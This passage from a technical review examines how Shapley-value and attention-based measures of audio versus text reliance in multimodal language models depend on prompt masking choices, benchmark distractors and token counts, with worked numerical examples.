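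For Qwen-Audio, going from 21% to 23% requires a relative increase of about 12%. The two models therefore changed by nearly the same proportion, which is expected if halving the windows affected both similarly. This match is weaker evidence than it looks because the percentages are rounded, and Qwen-Audio's true increase could be anywhere from 6% to 19%. A real increase in reliance on the audio could also produce the same pattern.

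### A low share and a correctly located bell

When Qwen-Audio answered the question about the bell, the audio contributed much less than the text. However, the audio's contributions to the word "bell" in its answer came largely from the moment the bell rings, so a low audio share does not mean that the model ignored the recording. Among the text tokens, the question's word for the bell also stood out.

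The audio share does not show how well a model has located a sound. Suppose the contributions add up to 79 for text and 21 for audio. The audio share is 21% whether the model has located a ringing bell well, with 15 of the 21 falling within the second in which it rings, or poorly, with the 21 spread evenly over ten seconds.

The audio also contributed strongly during a piano note that was unrelated to the correct answer. Morais and Fuentes suggest that this information may be useful to the model internally. One of the wrong options was a solo piano, so the model may have been comparing the note with that option, which would be a sensible use of the audio.

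MU-LLaMA, by contrast, had an audio share close to one half, but its strongest audio contributions were scattered over the clip even when the question was about a single sound. Some coincided with the relevant sound, though less clearly than in Qwen-Audio.

These observations come from 35 selected questions. For each model and set-up, the researchers took the five correctly answered questions with the highest audio shares and the five with the lowest, then removed duplicates and faulty items. Most of the 35 required listening to a longer passage. Correct answers may also show better localisation than wrong ones, so the bell is an illustration rather than a typical case.

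### Answers that the options give away

A low audio share on MuChoMusic may be due to the benchmark as much as to the model. Each question has three wrong options, or distractors:

- one that is relevant to the question but wrong for the track;
- one that is true of the track but does not answer the question;
- one that is neither true nor relevant.

A reader can often dismiss the two irrelevant options without hearing anything, and then has a 50% chance of guessing correctly. In an example from Zang and colleagues, the question is which instrument begins a piece, and the options are a synthesizer, a "rueful tune", an acoustic guitar and vocals. Llama 3.1 70B, a text-only model, ruled out the tune because it is not an instrument and chose the guitar, the correct answer, on the grounds that guitars often open folk, rock and pop songs. Eight of the 11 text-only models they tested scored above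 50% on the benchmark, and the best reached 56.4%.

Weck and colleagues had already seen signs of the problem. When they gave models only two options, questions were consistently harder if the wrong option was relevant. They also replaced the music with noise or a random track, and only two of their five models did significantly worse. Qwen-Audio was one of them, but MU-LLaMA was not, even though its audio share was near one half. These findings are compatible because audio can influence an answer without making it more accurate, and a model that scores 32% where guessing gives 25% has little accuracy to lose.

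To build a harder version, Zang and colleagues kept the questions and correct answers and replaced the distractors. A language model proposed many plausible wrong answers, and they selected the ones that a small text-only model, Qwen 2.5 7B, found most tempting. Their criterion is the probability that this model gives to the wrong options as a fraction of the probability it gives to all the options:

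$$\mathrm{PI} = \frac{p_{\text{text}}(\text{wrong options} \mid \text{question})}{p_{\text{text}}(\text{all options} \mid \text{question})}.$$

A model guessing at random among four options would have a PI of 0.75. The average was 0.427 on the original questions, so the text revealed a good deal about the answers. It rose to 0.861 on the new questions, which means that the wrong options mislead this particular model. Other text-only models scored close to chance, and the audio models fell to about chance or below when noise replaced the music.

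This suggests that Qwen-Audio's low audio share in the prompt-length experiment at least partly reflects a real reliance on text. If the options reveal much of the answer, a model that uses them should have a low audio share however the researcher divides the input. The experiment might also be less sensitive, since a model that hardly needs the recording is unlikely to use it differently when the prompt changes. Morais and Fuentes leave open whether the distractors explain their result. Repeating the experiment on the harder version would help answer this.

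The harder version keeps the flaws of the original questions. Two of them have "Not specified in the description" as the correct answer, and another asks who the main singer is, with "Male" as the correct answer. Zang and colleagues had a language model check all 1,187 questions. It flagged 16.9% as problematic, although some of its objections were mistaken. A newer benchmark, HumMusQA, may be a better basis for repeating the experiment. According to *PianoBench* (2026), experts wrote HumMusQA's questions and distractors, then answered the questions blind to remove weak distractors.

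### Newer audio models

No one appears to have repeated the comparison with and without the example on newer audio models in published work. In the nearest successor, *TRACE*, Morais, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied five of these models, including Qwen3-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3. They mixed recorded sounds into artificial 10-second scenes, so they knew exactly when each sound occurred, and asked yes-or-no questions about which sounds were present, how often and in what order. They masked only the audio, always in 20 windows of 500 milliseconds, so the length of the prompt does not affect how they divided the clip. However, the method does not produce an audio share to compare with the earlier ones.

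Their results extend the bell example to thousands of questions. Between 67% and 73% of the wrong answers were "grounded", meaning that the relevant sound received more credit per second than the clip as a whole. The models often located the right sound but still drew the wrong conclusion. Some answers would meet this low threshold by chance, but across all questions the relevant sounds received clearly more credit than their duration would predict.

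Morais and colleagues are also more cautious about small differences. When they compare models by the fraction of audio credit that falls on the relevant sound, they do not interpret gaps below about 0.05, because they averaged over only five random orders and had not measured how much the estimates vary from run to run. This threshold does not apply directly to the earlier experiment, which used ten orders and a different quantity. But the differences of 0.02 and 0.03 in that experiment also come without a measurement of run-to-run variation.

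Recording length can matter even when the prompt receives no credit. In *Dr. SHAP-AV*, Cappellazzo, Petridis and Pantic (2026) applied a similar measure to models that recognise speech from sound and lip movements, but left out the prompt tokens and divided the credit between audio and video only. As the recordings got longer, the audio share of one model, Whisper-Flamingo, fell from 75% to 69% in clean sound, while Omni-AVSR's rose slightly. AV-HuBERT's audio share fell in clean sound and rose slightly in heavy noise.

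The researchers attribute these trends to the models' designs. But longer recordings also have more pieces to mask, and the comparison does not separate this effect from that of model design. Cappellazzo and colleagues checked their sampling and found that two ways of estimating the Shapley values gave similar shares with 2,000 coalitions. Smaller samples gave more variable results, especially in heavy noise.

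## Which parts of the prompt should be masked and counted

Besides the question, a prompt may contain system instructions, an in-context example and markers that show where the audio begins. Researchers must decide which of these to mask and which to count when adding up the credit. That decision can change the audio share by far more than the two or three percentage points seen in the music experiment.

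There are five ways to treat an in-context example, and each answers a different question. The same choices exist for instructions.

| Treatment | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Mask it and count it as text | How is the credit for the answer divided among everything in the input? |
| Mask it but leave it out of the total | How does the clip compare with the question, averaged over intact, damaged and missing versions of the example? |
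| Hold it fixed | With the example in place, how does the clip compare with the question? |
| Treat it as one player | How much does the example as a whole contribute, next to the clip and the question? |
| Delete it | How does the clip compare with the question in a prompt without an example? |

### One game, four audio shares

Suppose an input has three players: the audio clip (A), the question (Q) and the in-context example (E). The scores below are invented.

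| Players present | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A | 0 |
| Q | 0 |
| E | 1 |
| A and Q | 4 |
| A and E | 1 |
| Q and E | 3 |
| A, Q and E | 8 |

The example has a value of 1 on its own, perhaps because it shows the model that answers begin with a letter in brackets. The clip and the question each have a value of 0 alone, and together they have a value of 4. Adding the example to both raises the value to 8.

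The clip, the question and the example can be added in six orders. The clip adds nothing in the three orders where it comes before the question. It adds 4 in the one order where it comes after the question but before the example, and 5 in the two orders where it comes last. Its Shapley value is the average over all six orders, (4 + 5 + 5)/6 = 2.33. The same calculation gives 3.33 for the question and 2.33 for the example.

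If the example is held fixed, the score starts at 1 and only the clip and the question are added. The clip adds nothing if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 2.5. The question adds 2 if it comes first and 7 if it comes second, so its value is 4.5. If the example is deleted, the clip and the question add 4 together and nothing separately, so each gets a value of 2.

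| Treatment of the example | Clip | Question | Example | Audio share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked and counted | 2.33 | 3.33 | 2.33 | 29% |
| Masked, not counted | 2.33 | 3.33 | left out | 41% |
| Held fixed | 2.50 | 4.50 | none | 36% |
| Deleted | 2.00 | 2.00 | none | 50% |

The first three rows describe the same model giving the same answer to the same input. The audio share ranges from 29% to 41% only because the researcher makes different choices about which parts of the prompt to mask and count. The last row describes a different input, with the example deleted. It is calculated on the assumption that deleting the example has the same effect on the score as masking it, which may not hold in a real model because deletion moves the remaining tokens to new positions.

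If the example is counted, the three values add up to 8, the whole change in the score. If the example is fixed, they add up to 7, the change in the score from when the model has only the example. If the example is masked but not counted, the total is 5.67, which is harder to interpret because it does not correspond to any change in the score.

The example is already a single player in this game, so treating it as one gives the result in the first row. If the question and the example were combined into one player, the text would be worth 5.5 and the clip 2.5, an audio share of 31%.

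### What happens when the example gets longer

A real example has many tokens. Suppose it consists of *n* tokens, each a separate player, and has its effect only if all of them are present. In the same game, the values of the clip and the question are then

$$\phi_A = 2 + \frac{1}{n+2}, \qquad \phi_Q = 2 + \frac{1}{n+2} + \frac{2}{n+1},$$

and the example's tokens share the rest of the 8 points. The opposite extreme is an example that has its full effect as soon as any one of its tokens is present. The table shows the audio share in both cases.

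| Tokens in the example | All needed: counted | All needed: not counted | Any one enough: counted | Any one enough: not counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 41% | 29% | 41% |
| 10 | 26% | 48% | 31% | 37% |
| 50 | 25% | 50% | 31% | 36% |

When the example is masked but not counted, its length can raise or lower the audio share. If the example helps only when all its tokens are present, a long example is almost never complete when the clip is unmasked, so the share approaches the 50% found when the example is deleted. If any one token is enough, at least one is almost always present by then, so the share approaches the 36% found when the example is held fixed. A researcher who measures 45% cannot tell which case applies.

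The audio share is 36% if the example is held fixed and 29% if it is treated as one player, whatever the example's length, as long as the number of audio pieces stays the same. Under the matching rule, the example can still change the share if the researcher counts its tokens when deciding how finely to cut the clip.

Treating the example as one player creates a new game, so its values are not directly comparable with those from separate tokens. Pozorski, Muszyński and Ganzha (2026) make this point about audio in *SGPA*. They gave the model LFM2-Audio-1.5B 100 short spoken prompts, each in a male and a female voice. They divided the recordings either into the model's own audio tokens, about 50 per prompt, or into one segment per word, about seven per prompt. With the female voice, the word segments reduced the average number of model runs from 2,552 to 59.

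The word segments also changed how concentrated the credit appeared to be, partly because the measures of concentration depend on the number of players. Pozorski and colleagues report the share of credit held by the top fifth of players, rounded up to a whole number of players. If all players had equal credit, the top 10 of 50 would hold 20% and the top two of seven would hold 29%. They also measure evenness by dividing the entropy of the credit by √*n*. This gives 0.55 for 50 equal players and 0.74 for seven, although the credit is perfectly even in both cases.

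### What published studies do

In their study of decoders, Parcalabescu and Frank mask and count the whole prompt, including the task wording. One of their prompts asks "Which caption is a correct description of the image?", then gives two captions labelled A and B and ends with "The correct answer is". About 20 of its words are the same for every image. On VALSE, a benchmark that uses such prompts, the four models had average text shares between 87% and 96% when answering. Part of those shares comes from the repeated words, but the published figures do not separate them from the captions.

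This is a reasonable measure of reliance on text as a whole, since the model needs instructions. It is less suitable for telling whether the model relied on the captions or the picture. A researcher could answer that with the same data by reporting the credit for the prompt's fixed wording, the captions and the picture separately.

Morais and Fuentes deliberately depart from this practice. They write that they did not mask the instructions, "only the question itself". They therefore held the system instructions fixed, but it is unclear whether they also held the in-context example fixed. They call the set-up with the example "Multiple-Choice with Previous Instructions", and the shorter set-up lacks only the example, so "instructions" could include the example.

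Other remarks suggest the opposite. One introduces the comparison as a test of the number of text tokens, and another, a warning about the size of the audio windows, makes most sense if the example's tokens helped determine the number of windows. The demo page by Morais and Fuentes doesn't resolve this, because it uses "question" to label the prompt that the model receives.

The ambiguity affects what their result can mean:

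| Status of the example | How counting could affect the comparison |
|---|---|
| Masked and counted | Through both the text players and the audio windows |
| Held fixed, but included when setting the number of windows | Through the audio windows only |
| Held fixed and not included | Not at all |

In the last case, the slightly higher audio share with the example would have to come from something else, such as a change in how the model used the clip or worded its answer. Anyone building on these figures should first check in the released code which tokens were players.

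Cappellazzo and colleagues leave out the prompt, which suits their question. Their models always transcribe speech, and the researchers want to know whether the transcription depends more on sound or on lip movements. Leaving out all the text would not work for questions about music, because audio would be the only input counted and its share would be 100% for every model.

Their results also show that a share calculated without the prompt can respond to a real change in the input. As they added noise to the speech, the audio share of most models fell from 63–73% to 39–46%. Noise doesn't change the number of audio or video players, so a change in those counts cannot explain the fall. One model, Auto-AVSR, stayed at about 57% throughout, which the researchers attribute to its fixed way of combining the two streams.

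Cappellazzo and colleagues also had to make the players comparable. Whisper-Flamingo's audio encoder produces 50 features per second and its video encoder 25, so they masked two audio features at a time to make each player cover 0.04 seconds of either sound or video. Unlike the matching rule, this division doesn't depend on the prompt's length.

Work on text-only models often holds the request fixed. *TokenShapley* (2025) looks for the words in a reference text that led to each word of an answer, so it treats the reference tokens as players and always includes the user's query. *TracLLM* (2025) also keeps the instruction in place while adding and removing passages. Both methods trace a response to parts of the supplied material, and an answer produced without the request would be of little use for that.

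*A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) uses whole components of a prompt as players. Alternative versions of a component, such as two versions of an instruction, cannot appear in the same prompt, so the method averages a component's effect only over the prompts in which it could occur. A study of several in-context examples could use the same approach to avoid scoring impossible combinations.

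Researchers agree more about marker tokens. Morais and Fuentes never mask the markers that introduce audio or label the question and the answer. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that reason about images, also leaves the chat template's tokens unchanged. It changes only the image in one test and both the image and the question in another.

A good reason to hold markers fixed is that masking them could make the audio share too low. Suppose the model can use the clip only if the marker before it is intact. Neither would then be useful without the other, so the Shapley value would give half of the clip's credit to the marker. If the marker counted as text, that half would be added to the text share, although the marker contains no information about the answer.

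The mllm-shap toolkit from Pozorski and colleagues records each token's role and modality, so researchers can report exactly which tokens were players and which were fixed.

### Reasons to mask the example and reasons to leave it in place

The main reason to mask an in-context example is that it influences the answer, so holding it fixed can hide a strong reliance on text. In an extreme case, the example's answer is "(B)" and the model copies the letter, so the score is 8 whenever the example is present and 0 otherwise. If the example is masked and counted, it gets all the credit and the audio share is correctly 0%.

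If the example is held fixed, neither the clip nor the question changes the score, so the audio share is 0 divided by 0. In a real model, the share would depend on small, incidental shifts in the raw scores. With equal numbers of audio and text players, it could easily be near 50%, and a model that ignored the recording would look balanced. Researchers who hold an example fixed should also report how much the score changes when the clip and the question are masked, because the share means little if the score hardly changes.

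One argument against masking an example is that it often sets the format of the answer. Morais and Fuentes add up the credit for every token of the answer, including punctuation. Suppose the model wrote "(B) Bell" because the example used this format. Masking the example could lower the scores of the bracket and the letter even if the model still recognised the bell just as well. The example would then receive credit for the punctuation, which is real reliance on text but has little to do with whether the model used the audio. Scoring only the tokens that distinguish the chosen option from the others would reduce this problem.

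Another reason is that token-level masking produces prompts unlike those the model saw in training. In a random order of arrival, a given audio piece comes after all 50 tokens of an example with probability 1/51, and before all of them with the same probability. In the other 96% of orders, the piece arrives while the example is partly masked. The example might then consist of a question with half its words missing, followed by two of the four options and no answer. The measured value of the audio is therefore mostly an average over such prompts.

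Treating the example as one player avoids these fragments while still giving the example credit. This is probably the best default for a study of prompt length, with the values for the clip, the question and the example reported separately. In the worked game, those values are 2.33, 3.33 and 2.33, from which a reader can calculate both the 29% and the 41%. A second run with the example held fixed would add the 36%, which shows how the clip and the question compare under the prompt the model actually received.

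Under this default, the example's single value would not show which of its words mattered. To find out whether the model copied a letter or learned a format, researchers would need to score the example's tokens separately or edit the example. The question's tokens would also remain separate players, so a longer question could still change the share.

### What to put in place of masked text

Researchers disagree about which filler for masked text is neutral. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses a mask token, which replaces only "green" when that word is masked in "He is a green hand". The paper argues that this removes the word's meaning without giving the model an unfamiliar input.

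*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a strong reason to doubt this for most current models. The model in that study was trained to predict masked tokens, so it could treat the mask token as a sign that information was missing. Models that write from left to right, including Qwen-Audio and MU-LLaMA, are not trained this way. The paper adds that these models are also unfamiliar with padding tokens and blank embeddings, in which all the numbers representing a token are set to zero.

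Masking an example with an unsuitable filler can inflate the example's credit. In the worked game, the clip and the question are worth 4 together when the example is masked. If the row of mask tokens disrupts the model and lowers this score to 3, the example's value rises from 2.33 to 2.67 and the audio share falls from 29% to 27%. The example is no more useful than before, but its value now includes part of the drop in score that the mask tokens caused.

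A researcher can check for this problem by running the prompt once with the whole example masked and once with the example deleted. If the model's original answer scores much lower with the example masked than with it deleted, the filler itself is probably lowering the score. The comparison is imperfect because deletion also shortens the sequence, but it needs only two extra runs per question.

One can also repeat the analysis with another filler. To compare methods for finding important tokens, *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) first set the embeddings of the removed tokens to zero, then repeated the comparison with padding tokens in their place. With padding, one of the paper's own methods was best or tied for best in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, and on the LLaMA and Qwen models the ranking against rival methods did not change.

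This is encouraging for rankings, but the size of an audio share could change a good deal while the ranking stayed the same. The paper also avoids tokens that mark the beginning or end of a text, because models can give them a lot of attention whatever their content, but padding introduces such tokens in Qwen, where the padding token is also the end-of-text token.

Some methods avoid fillers. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) keeps a masked token in the sequence but prevents every position from attending to it, so the other tokens keep their places. Its tests hide at most 20% of the context, a much smaller disturbance than in a Shapley calculation, which hides half of the players on average. Masking also forces the model to redistribute its attention among the remaining tokens, so this approach may not be neutral either.

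*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses the model's own next-token probabilities to calculate how likely a response would be without the information from one prompt token. If this differs greatly from the response's probability with the token present, that suggests the token was important. Masking is meant to achieve something similar, but this method scores only one token at a time. A Shapley version would have to drop the information from many tokens together, and the number of possible wordings grows very quickly with each token dropped.

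Audio raises the same issue. Morais and Fuentes mention white noise and an average of the neighbouring segments as alternatives to silence. Akman, Sun and Schuller (2025) instead had an audio language model generate a plausible replacement for each removed part, and tested this on spotting keywords and recognising emotions in speech. Generated sound avoids abrupt gaps, but it may restore what was removed. If a bell rings before and after the gap, the generator could put the bell back, and the removed segment would then seem unimportant.

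Cappellazzo and colleagues set masked features to zero and acknowledge that this may not correspond to true absence. They argue that the trends should still reflect real differences because they used the same masking for all models and conditions. This is convincing for one model under different levels of noise, but less so for comparisons between models, because zero may be an ordinary value in one model and very unusual in another. They also mask some systems after the audio and video have been converted for the language model, and others before the two streams are combined.

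### Examples with their own audio or images

The example in the MuChoMusic prompt is text-only, so any credit it receives counts only toward the text share. Other prompts include a recording or picture with each example. When the examples include recordings, the audio share could cover all the audio in the prompt or only the audio that belongs to the question.

Suppose the absolute values are 2 for the clip the question is about, 2 for the example's clip, 4 for the question and 2 for the example's text. If both clips count as audio, the audio share is 4/10, or 40%. If only the clip the question is about counts, the share is 2/10, or 20%. The 40% measures how much the model responds to sound of any kind. The 20% is the relevant figure for checking whether the model used the recording it was asked about.

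The difference grows with the number of examples. If a prompt has three examples and all the clips are the same length, three quarters of the audio belongs to other questions. Cutting all the audio into equal pieces would also give the examples three times as many players as the clip being asked about, which could bring back the counting effect within the audio.

Masking an example's recording and text separately creates more odd inputs. If the recording is silenced, the example's answer may describe a trumpet that is no longer there. If the text is masked, the model gets an unexplained piece of music before the one it is asked about. Treating each example's recording and text as a single player avoids this, but the credit then belongs to neither modality and should be reported as a third category, next to the audio and text of the actual question.

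That category cannot show whether the model used the example's recording or only its text. To find out, the researcher could keep the text and swap the recording for one that makes the example's answer wrong. If the score for the model's original answer to the real question stays the same, the model probably relied little on the match between the example's sound and its answer. That would fit the results of *When Demonstrations Fail*.

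## Attention measures and the correction for token counts

When a model generates a token, each layer gives every earlier token a weight that determines how much of that token's content enters the calculation. These attention weights add up to 1, so more weight on one token leaves less for the others.

Researchers can read attention weights from an ordinary run, without the masking and sampling that token-level Shapley shares require, but they still have to decide how to compare a question of 15 tokens with a video of more than 2,000. Dividing by the number of tokens, which seems the natural correction, can reverse the result and makes it depend on prompt length in a new way.

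### Three figures from the same weights

Wu and colleagues start with the attention weights from output tokens to input tokens. They average these weights over a pair of layers and over the heads, which are parallel sets of weights within a layer. They then scale the result so that text's total share of attention, $A_T$, and the non-text share, $A_O$, add up to 1.

They also define two indices that take account of the number of text tokens, $n_T$, and of non-text tokens, $n_O$. The Modality Dominance Index (MDI) compares the average text token with the average non-text token:

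$$\mathrm{MDI} = \frac{A_T / n_T}{A_O / n_O}.$$

The Attention Efficiency Index (AEI) divides text's share of attention by its share of the tokens:

$$\mathrm{AEI} = \frac{A_T/(A_T + A_O)}{n_T/(n_T + n_O)}.$$

In both cases, a value above 1 means that text gets a larger share of the attention than its share of the tokens. Wu and colleagues call an MDI above 1 "text dominance". The table gives their results for the last two layers of four models.

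| Model | Text tokens | Other tokens | Text's share of attention | MDI | AEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 15 | 2,339 video | 49.1% | 157.53 | 76.26 |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | 71 | 80 audio | 50.7% | 1.16 | 1.08 |
| ChatTS-14B | 67 | 33 time-series | 92.4% | 3.52 | 1.37 |
| GraphGPT-7B | 597 | 25 graph | 86.0% | 0.20 | 0.90 |

In VideoLLaMA3-7B, the video gets 50.9% of the attention, slightly more than the text. Yet the MDI is 157.53 in favour of text, because about half the attention is spread over 15 text tokens and the other half over more than 2,300 video tokens. In GraphGPT-7B, which answers questions about networks of linked items, text gets 86% of the attention, but the MDI is 0.20, which counts as dominance by the graph.

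The same reversal occurs with a measure based on more than attention weights. Cascone and colleagues calculate how much the content read from each position adds to the model's raw score for a word. In all nine audio-visual models they tested, video contributed more in total than audio. Dividing each total by its number of positions put audio ahead in eight of the nine. In Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, for example, video supplied 26% of the score for words describing a sound event and audio 9%, but audio contributed more than three times as much per position. The researchers caution that the per-position figure does not measure a modality's importance.

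The total better indicates how much of what a model reads comes from the video, while the per-token figure is more useful for judging whether some video tokens could be deleted.

### The ceiling on the efficiency index

Text's share of the attention cannot exceed 100%, so the AEI cannot exceed one divided by text's share of the tokens. The maximum is 100 if text makes up 1% of the tokens and 5 if it makes up 20%. A model that gives text 90% of its attention would score 90 in the first case and 4.5 in the second.

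This makes the AEI misleading for comparing models whose inputs differ in length. ChatTS-14B scores only 1.37, but the highest score it could get is 1.48. VideoLLaMA3-7B scores 76.26 out of a possible 155. The AEI therefore ranks the video model as by far the most text-heavy of the four, although it gives text a smaller share of its attention than the other three do.

The MDI has no ceiling, since it grows without limit as the attention to the other modality approaches zero. But for a single input, the two indices contain the same information. If $q$ is text's share of the tokens, then

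$$\mathrm{AEI} = \frac{\mathrm{MDI}}{1 - q + q\,\mathrm{MDI}}.$$

Both are therefore above 1 or both are below 1, and when the token counts stay the same they rise and fall together.

The relation is useful for checking published figures. In an earlier version of the paper, the MDI of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on images rises from 2.26 in the first layers to 33.10 in the last, while the AEI falls from 14.24 to 1.42. The two measures cannot move in opposite directions when the images and questions are the same. The attention totals and token counts in the appendix give an AEI of about 1.5 in the first layers and 14.2 in the last, so the two printed values were probably swapped.

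The relation holds only approximately for averages over many inputs. For the MDI, Wu and colleagues divide attention by the token count within each sample, average the results over samples and then take the ratio of text to non-text. The AEI instead uses average attention and average token counts. Samples with very short texts therefore count for more in the MDI. Calculated from the average totals, VideoLLaMA3-7B's MDI is 148 instead of 157.53, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's late-layer MDI is 25 instead of 33.10.

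### Adding text that gets little attention

In an invented example, a prompt has 100 text tokens and 400 audio tokens, and each modality gets half of the attention. A researcher then adds text that the model largely ignores, such as standard instructions.

| Prompt | Text's share of attention | MDI | AEI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| 100 text tokens added, with no attention | 50% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
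| 300 text tokens added, with no attention | 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 100 text tokens added, with 4% of attention | 52% | 2.2 | 1.6 |

With 300 ignored tokens, the MDI falls from 4 to 1, which indicates perfect balance, even though the model still divides its attention between audio and text in the same way. The last row is probably more realistic, because real tokens nearly always get some attention. In that row, text's total share of attention rises while both indices fall, so researchers using different measures could reach opposite conclusions about whether the longer prompt made the model more text-heavy.

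If the other tokens keep their raw attention scores, added text can only increase text's total share of attention. The added text lowers the MDI if the new tokens get less attention than the average text token did before. An in-context example could raise or lower the MDI, since its answer may attract a lot of attention and its repeated wording very little.

A single token, such as the marker at the beginning of the sequence, can also take a large part of the attention. *On the Risk of Misleading Reports* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2025) studies models that diagnose from medical images and written reports. It sets this marker's attention weight to zero because the marker confounds the comparison between image and text.

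Wu and colleagues' published algorithm has no such step. If the marker counts as text, it could have a large effect when there are only 15 text tokens. Suppose it received 30 of the 49 percentage points of attention that VideoLLaMA3-7B gives to text. Leaving it out would lower the MDI from about 150 to about 60. The lower value would still favour text, but the difference would come from one token that contains no information about the video or the question.

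The model's own answer also draws attention away from the image as it grows. *Losing Sight of the Image in Long Chart Extraction* (2026) tracks a model's attention as it lists the data points in a chart, which can take thousands of tokens. Attention to the image fell over the course of the output in all 50 real charts. To remove the effect of the growing list, the study also calculates the image's share of the attention given to the prompt, whose length is fixed. That share fell in 38 of the 50 charts, which suggests that the growing list explains some of the decline but not all of it.

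A study of prompt length could similarly compare attention to only the clip and the question, leaving out the in-context example. Within one head, the ratio of attention between two tokens depends only on their raw scores, so a third token cannot change it merely by taking up attention. The example can still change the ratio by altering how the model represents the clip or the question, which is a real effect of the example.

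### Repeating the audio

Wu and colleagues tested the effect of token counts on Qwen2-Audio-7B, using recordings of emotional conversations from the IEMOCAP collection. They kept the text the same and repeated the audio tokens. In the last two layers, the MDI rose from 1.16 to 6.73 with five repetitions and to 8.70 with ten. They conclude that text dominance grows with the number of non-text tokens.

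Much of that growth comes from the formula for the MDI, which contains the factor $n_O$. Ten copies of the audio multiply the index by ten if the total attention to audio and text stays the same. Dividing by the number of copies removes this increase.

| Copies of the audio | MDI | MDI divided by copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 6.73 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 8.70 | 0.87 |

The last column is proportional to the ratio of total text attention to total audio attention. This ratio rises by 16% with five copies, then falls to 25% below its starting point with ten. The MDI, however, grows more than sevenfold. Based on the average token counts, text's share of attention goes from 51% to 54% and then to 44%.

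These shares are approximate because the MDI is built from averages of ratios. Multiplying the AEI by text's share of the tokens gives a second estimate of text's share of attention. For the audio model's last layers, these estimates are 51%, 65% and 41% with one, five and ten copies. The two methods' estimates differ noticeably for five copies, but in both, text's share is lower with ten copies than with one.

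The time-series and graph models went through the same test. The table is based on the second estimate and on the assumption that the token counts grew in exact proportion to the number of copies.

| Model and layers | MDI with 1, 5 and 10 copies | Text's share of attention |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio-7B, first two | 1.02, 2.65, 2.80 | 48%, 26%, 14% |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B, middle two | 3.24, 8.09, 10.10 | 73%, 54%, 30% |
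| Qwen2-Audio-7B, last two | 1.16, 6.73, 8.70 | 51%, 65%, 41% |
| ChatTS-14B, last two | 3.52, 9.28, 16.25 | 92%, 89%, 88% |
| GraphGPT-7B, last two | 0.20, 0.69, 1.35 | 86%, 81%, 81% |

In every row, the MDI rises although text's total share of attention ends lower than it began. GraphGPT-7B changes from graph-dominant to text-dominant by the MDI, even though its text lost about five percentage points of attention. In the first layers of the audio model, the repeated audio took most of the attention away from the text, but the MDI still nearly tripled.

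The total share also depends on the number of tokens, so it is not a neutral alternative. If every copy had kept the original's raw attention score, the MDI in the audio model's last layers would have stayed at 1.16, but text's total share would have dropped from 51% to 9% with ten copies. The model would then have seemed to use audio much more, although the copies add no new sound.

*MOSAIC-VLA* (Zhou, Tan and colleagues, 2026) examines how merging image tokens affects attention in models that control robots from camera images and a written instruction. Engineers merge neighbouring image tokens into one to save computing time. A token with raw score $\ell$ gets attention in proportion to $e^{\ell}$, so four tokens with the same score together get $4e^{\ell}$, and the single token that replaces them gets only $e^{\ell}$. In the robot model π0.5, merging in groups of four should therefore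 cut the ratio of image attention to other attention to 25% of its former value. The measured median was 24%.

The average image token in π0.5 received about the same attention relative to text when the number of tokens changed, so the total changed with that number. In the last layers of Qwen2-Audio, the total stayed roughly the same, so the attention per token changed instead. No single formula corrects for the number of tokens in both cases. A researcher would have to find out how a particular model responds to more tokens before choosing a correction.

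### The attention-dilution explanation

Wu and colleagues attribute the high MDI values to what they call attention dilution. Encoders turn a video or recording into many tokens that largely repeat one another, so the model spreads its attention thinly over them, while a few text tokens carry concentrated information. This fits the last layers in the repetition experiment, where each copy of the audio got much less attention than the original had.

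The proposed remedy is to delete redundant tokens, which improves the index. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, deleting 90% of the image tokens at random lowers the late-layer MDI from 15.63 to 3.49. If the total attention to the text and to the image had stayed the same, the MDI would have fallen by a factor of ten, to 1.56. The smaller drop implies that the ratio of text attention to image attention more than doubled, so the model's attention shifted towards text even though the index moved closer to balance.

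The MDI also does not distinguish useful image tokens from useless ones. Wu and colleagues compared deleting tokens at random with two methods that keep those that seem most important.

| Image tokens kept | Late-layer MDI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 15.63 | 33.2% |
| 10%, chosen at random | 3.49 | 30.3% |
| 10%, chosen by FastV | 3.51 | 33.4% |
| 10%, chosen by FasterVLM | 3.46 | 33.7% |

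The three reduced versions have almost the same MDI, but random deletion lowers accuracy by about three points, and the other two do not lower it. The benchmark, MMMU-Pro, is hard for this model, so the differences are small in absolute terms. A test with video shows the same pattern more clearly. Keeping a well-chosen half of the tokens raised accuracy from 61% to 64%, while keeping a random half lowered it to 58%. The MDI fell from 524 to 272 and 314, respectively, compared with the 262 that halving the tokens would give by itself.

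Another result casts doubt on the MDI as a measure of reliance. Wu and colleagues grouped MMMU-Pro questions by the MDI of LLaVA-1.5-7B and compared accuracy with and without the images. Including the images changed accuracy by about −5 to +20 percentage points, depending on the group, and the gain was largest where the MDI was highest. The model therefore depended most on the images for the questions where its MDI indicated the most text dominance.

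They interpret this as misallocation, meaning that the model pays too little attention to images on the questions where it needs them. But such questions may also depend on a small detail. The model could then focus on a few patches and ignore the rest, which would lower the average attention per image token without indicating neglect. The grouping covers only one model and one benchmark, and Wu and colleagues advise caution in interpreting it.

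They also warn that both indices describe where attention goes and do not measure a modality's causal importance. The repetition experiment is also limited because copying tokens may disrupt the model's positional information as well as increase the token count.

Two other studies support the warning. In *Losing Sight of the Image in Long Chart Extraction*, attention to the image was not reliably related to whether a data point was correct once the point's position in the output was held constant. Cascone and colleagues compared several measures with the effects of silencing the audio or blacking out the video. Scores based on attention matched those effects less well than measures that also take the content of each token into account.

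Still, attention can strongly affect what a model does. Zhou and colleagues left all the image tokens in place and reduced their share of attention to about a quarter of its usual value. The success rate on simulated robot tasks fell from 99% to 53% in π0.5 and from 96% to 44.5% in a second model.

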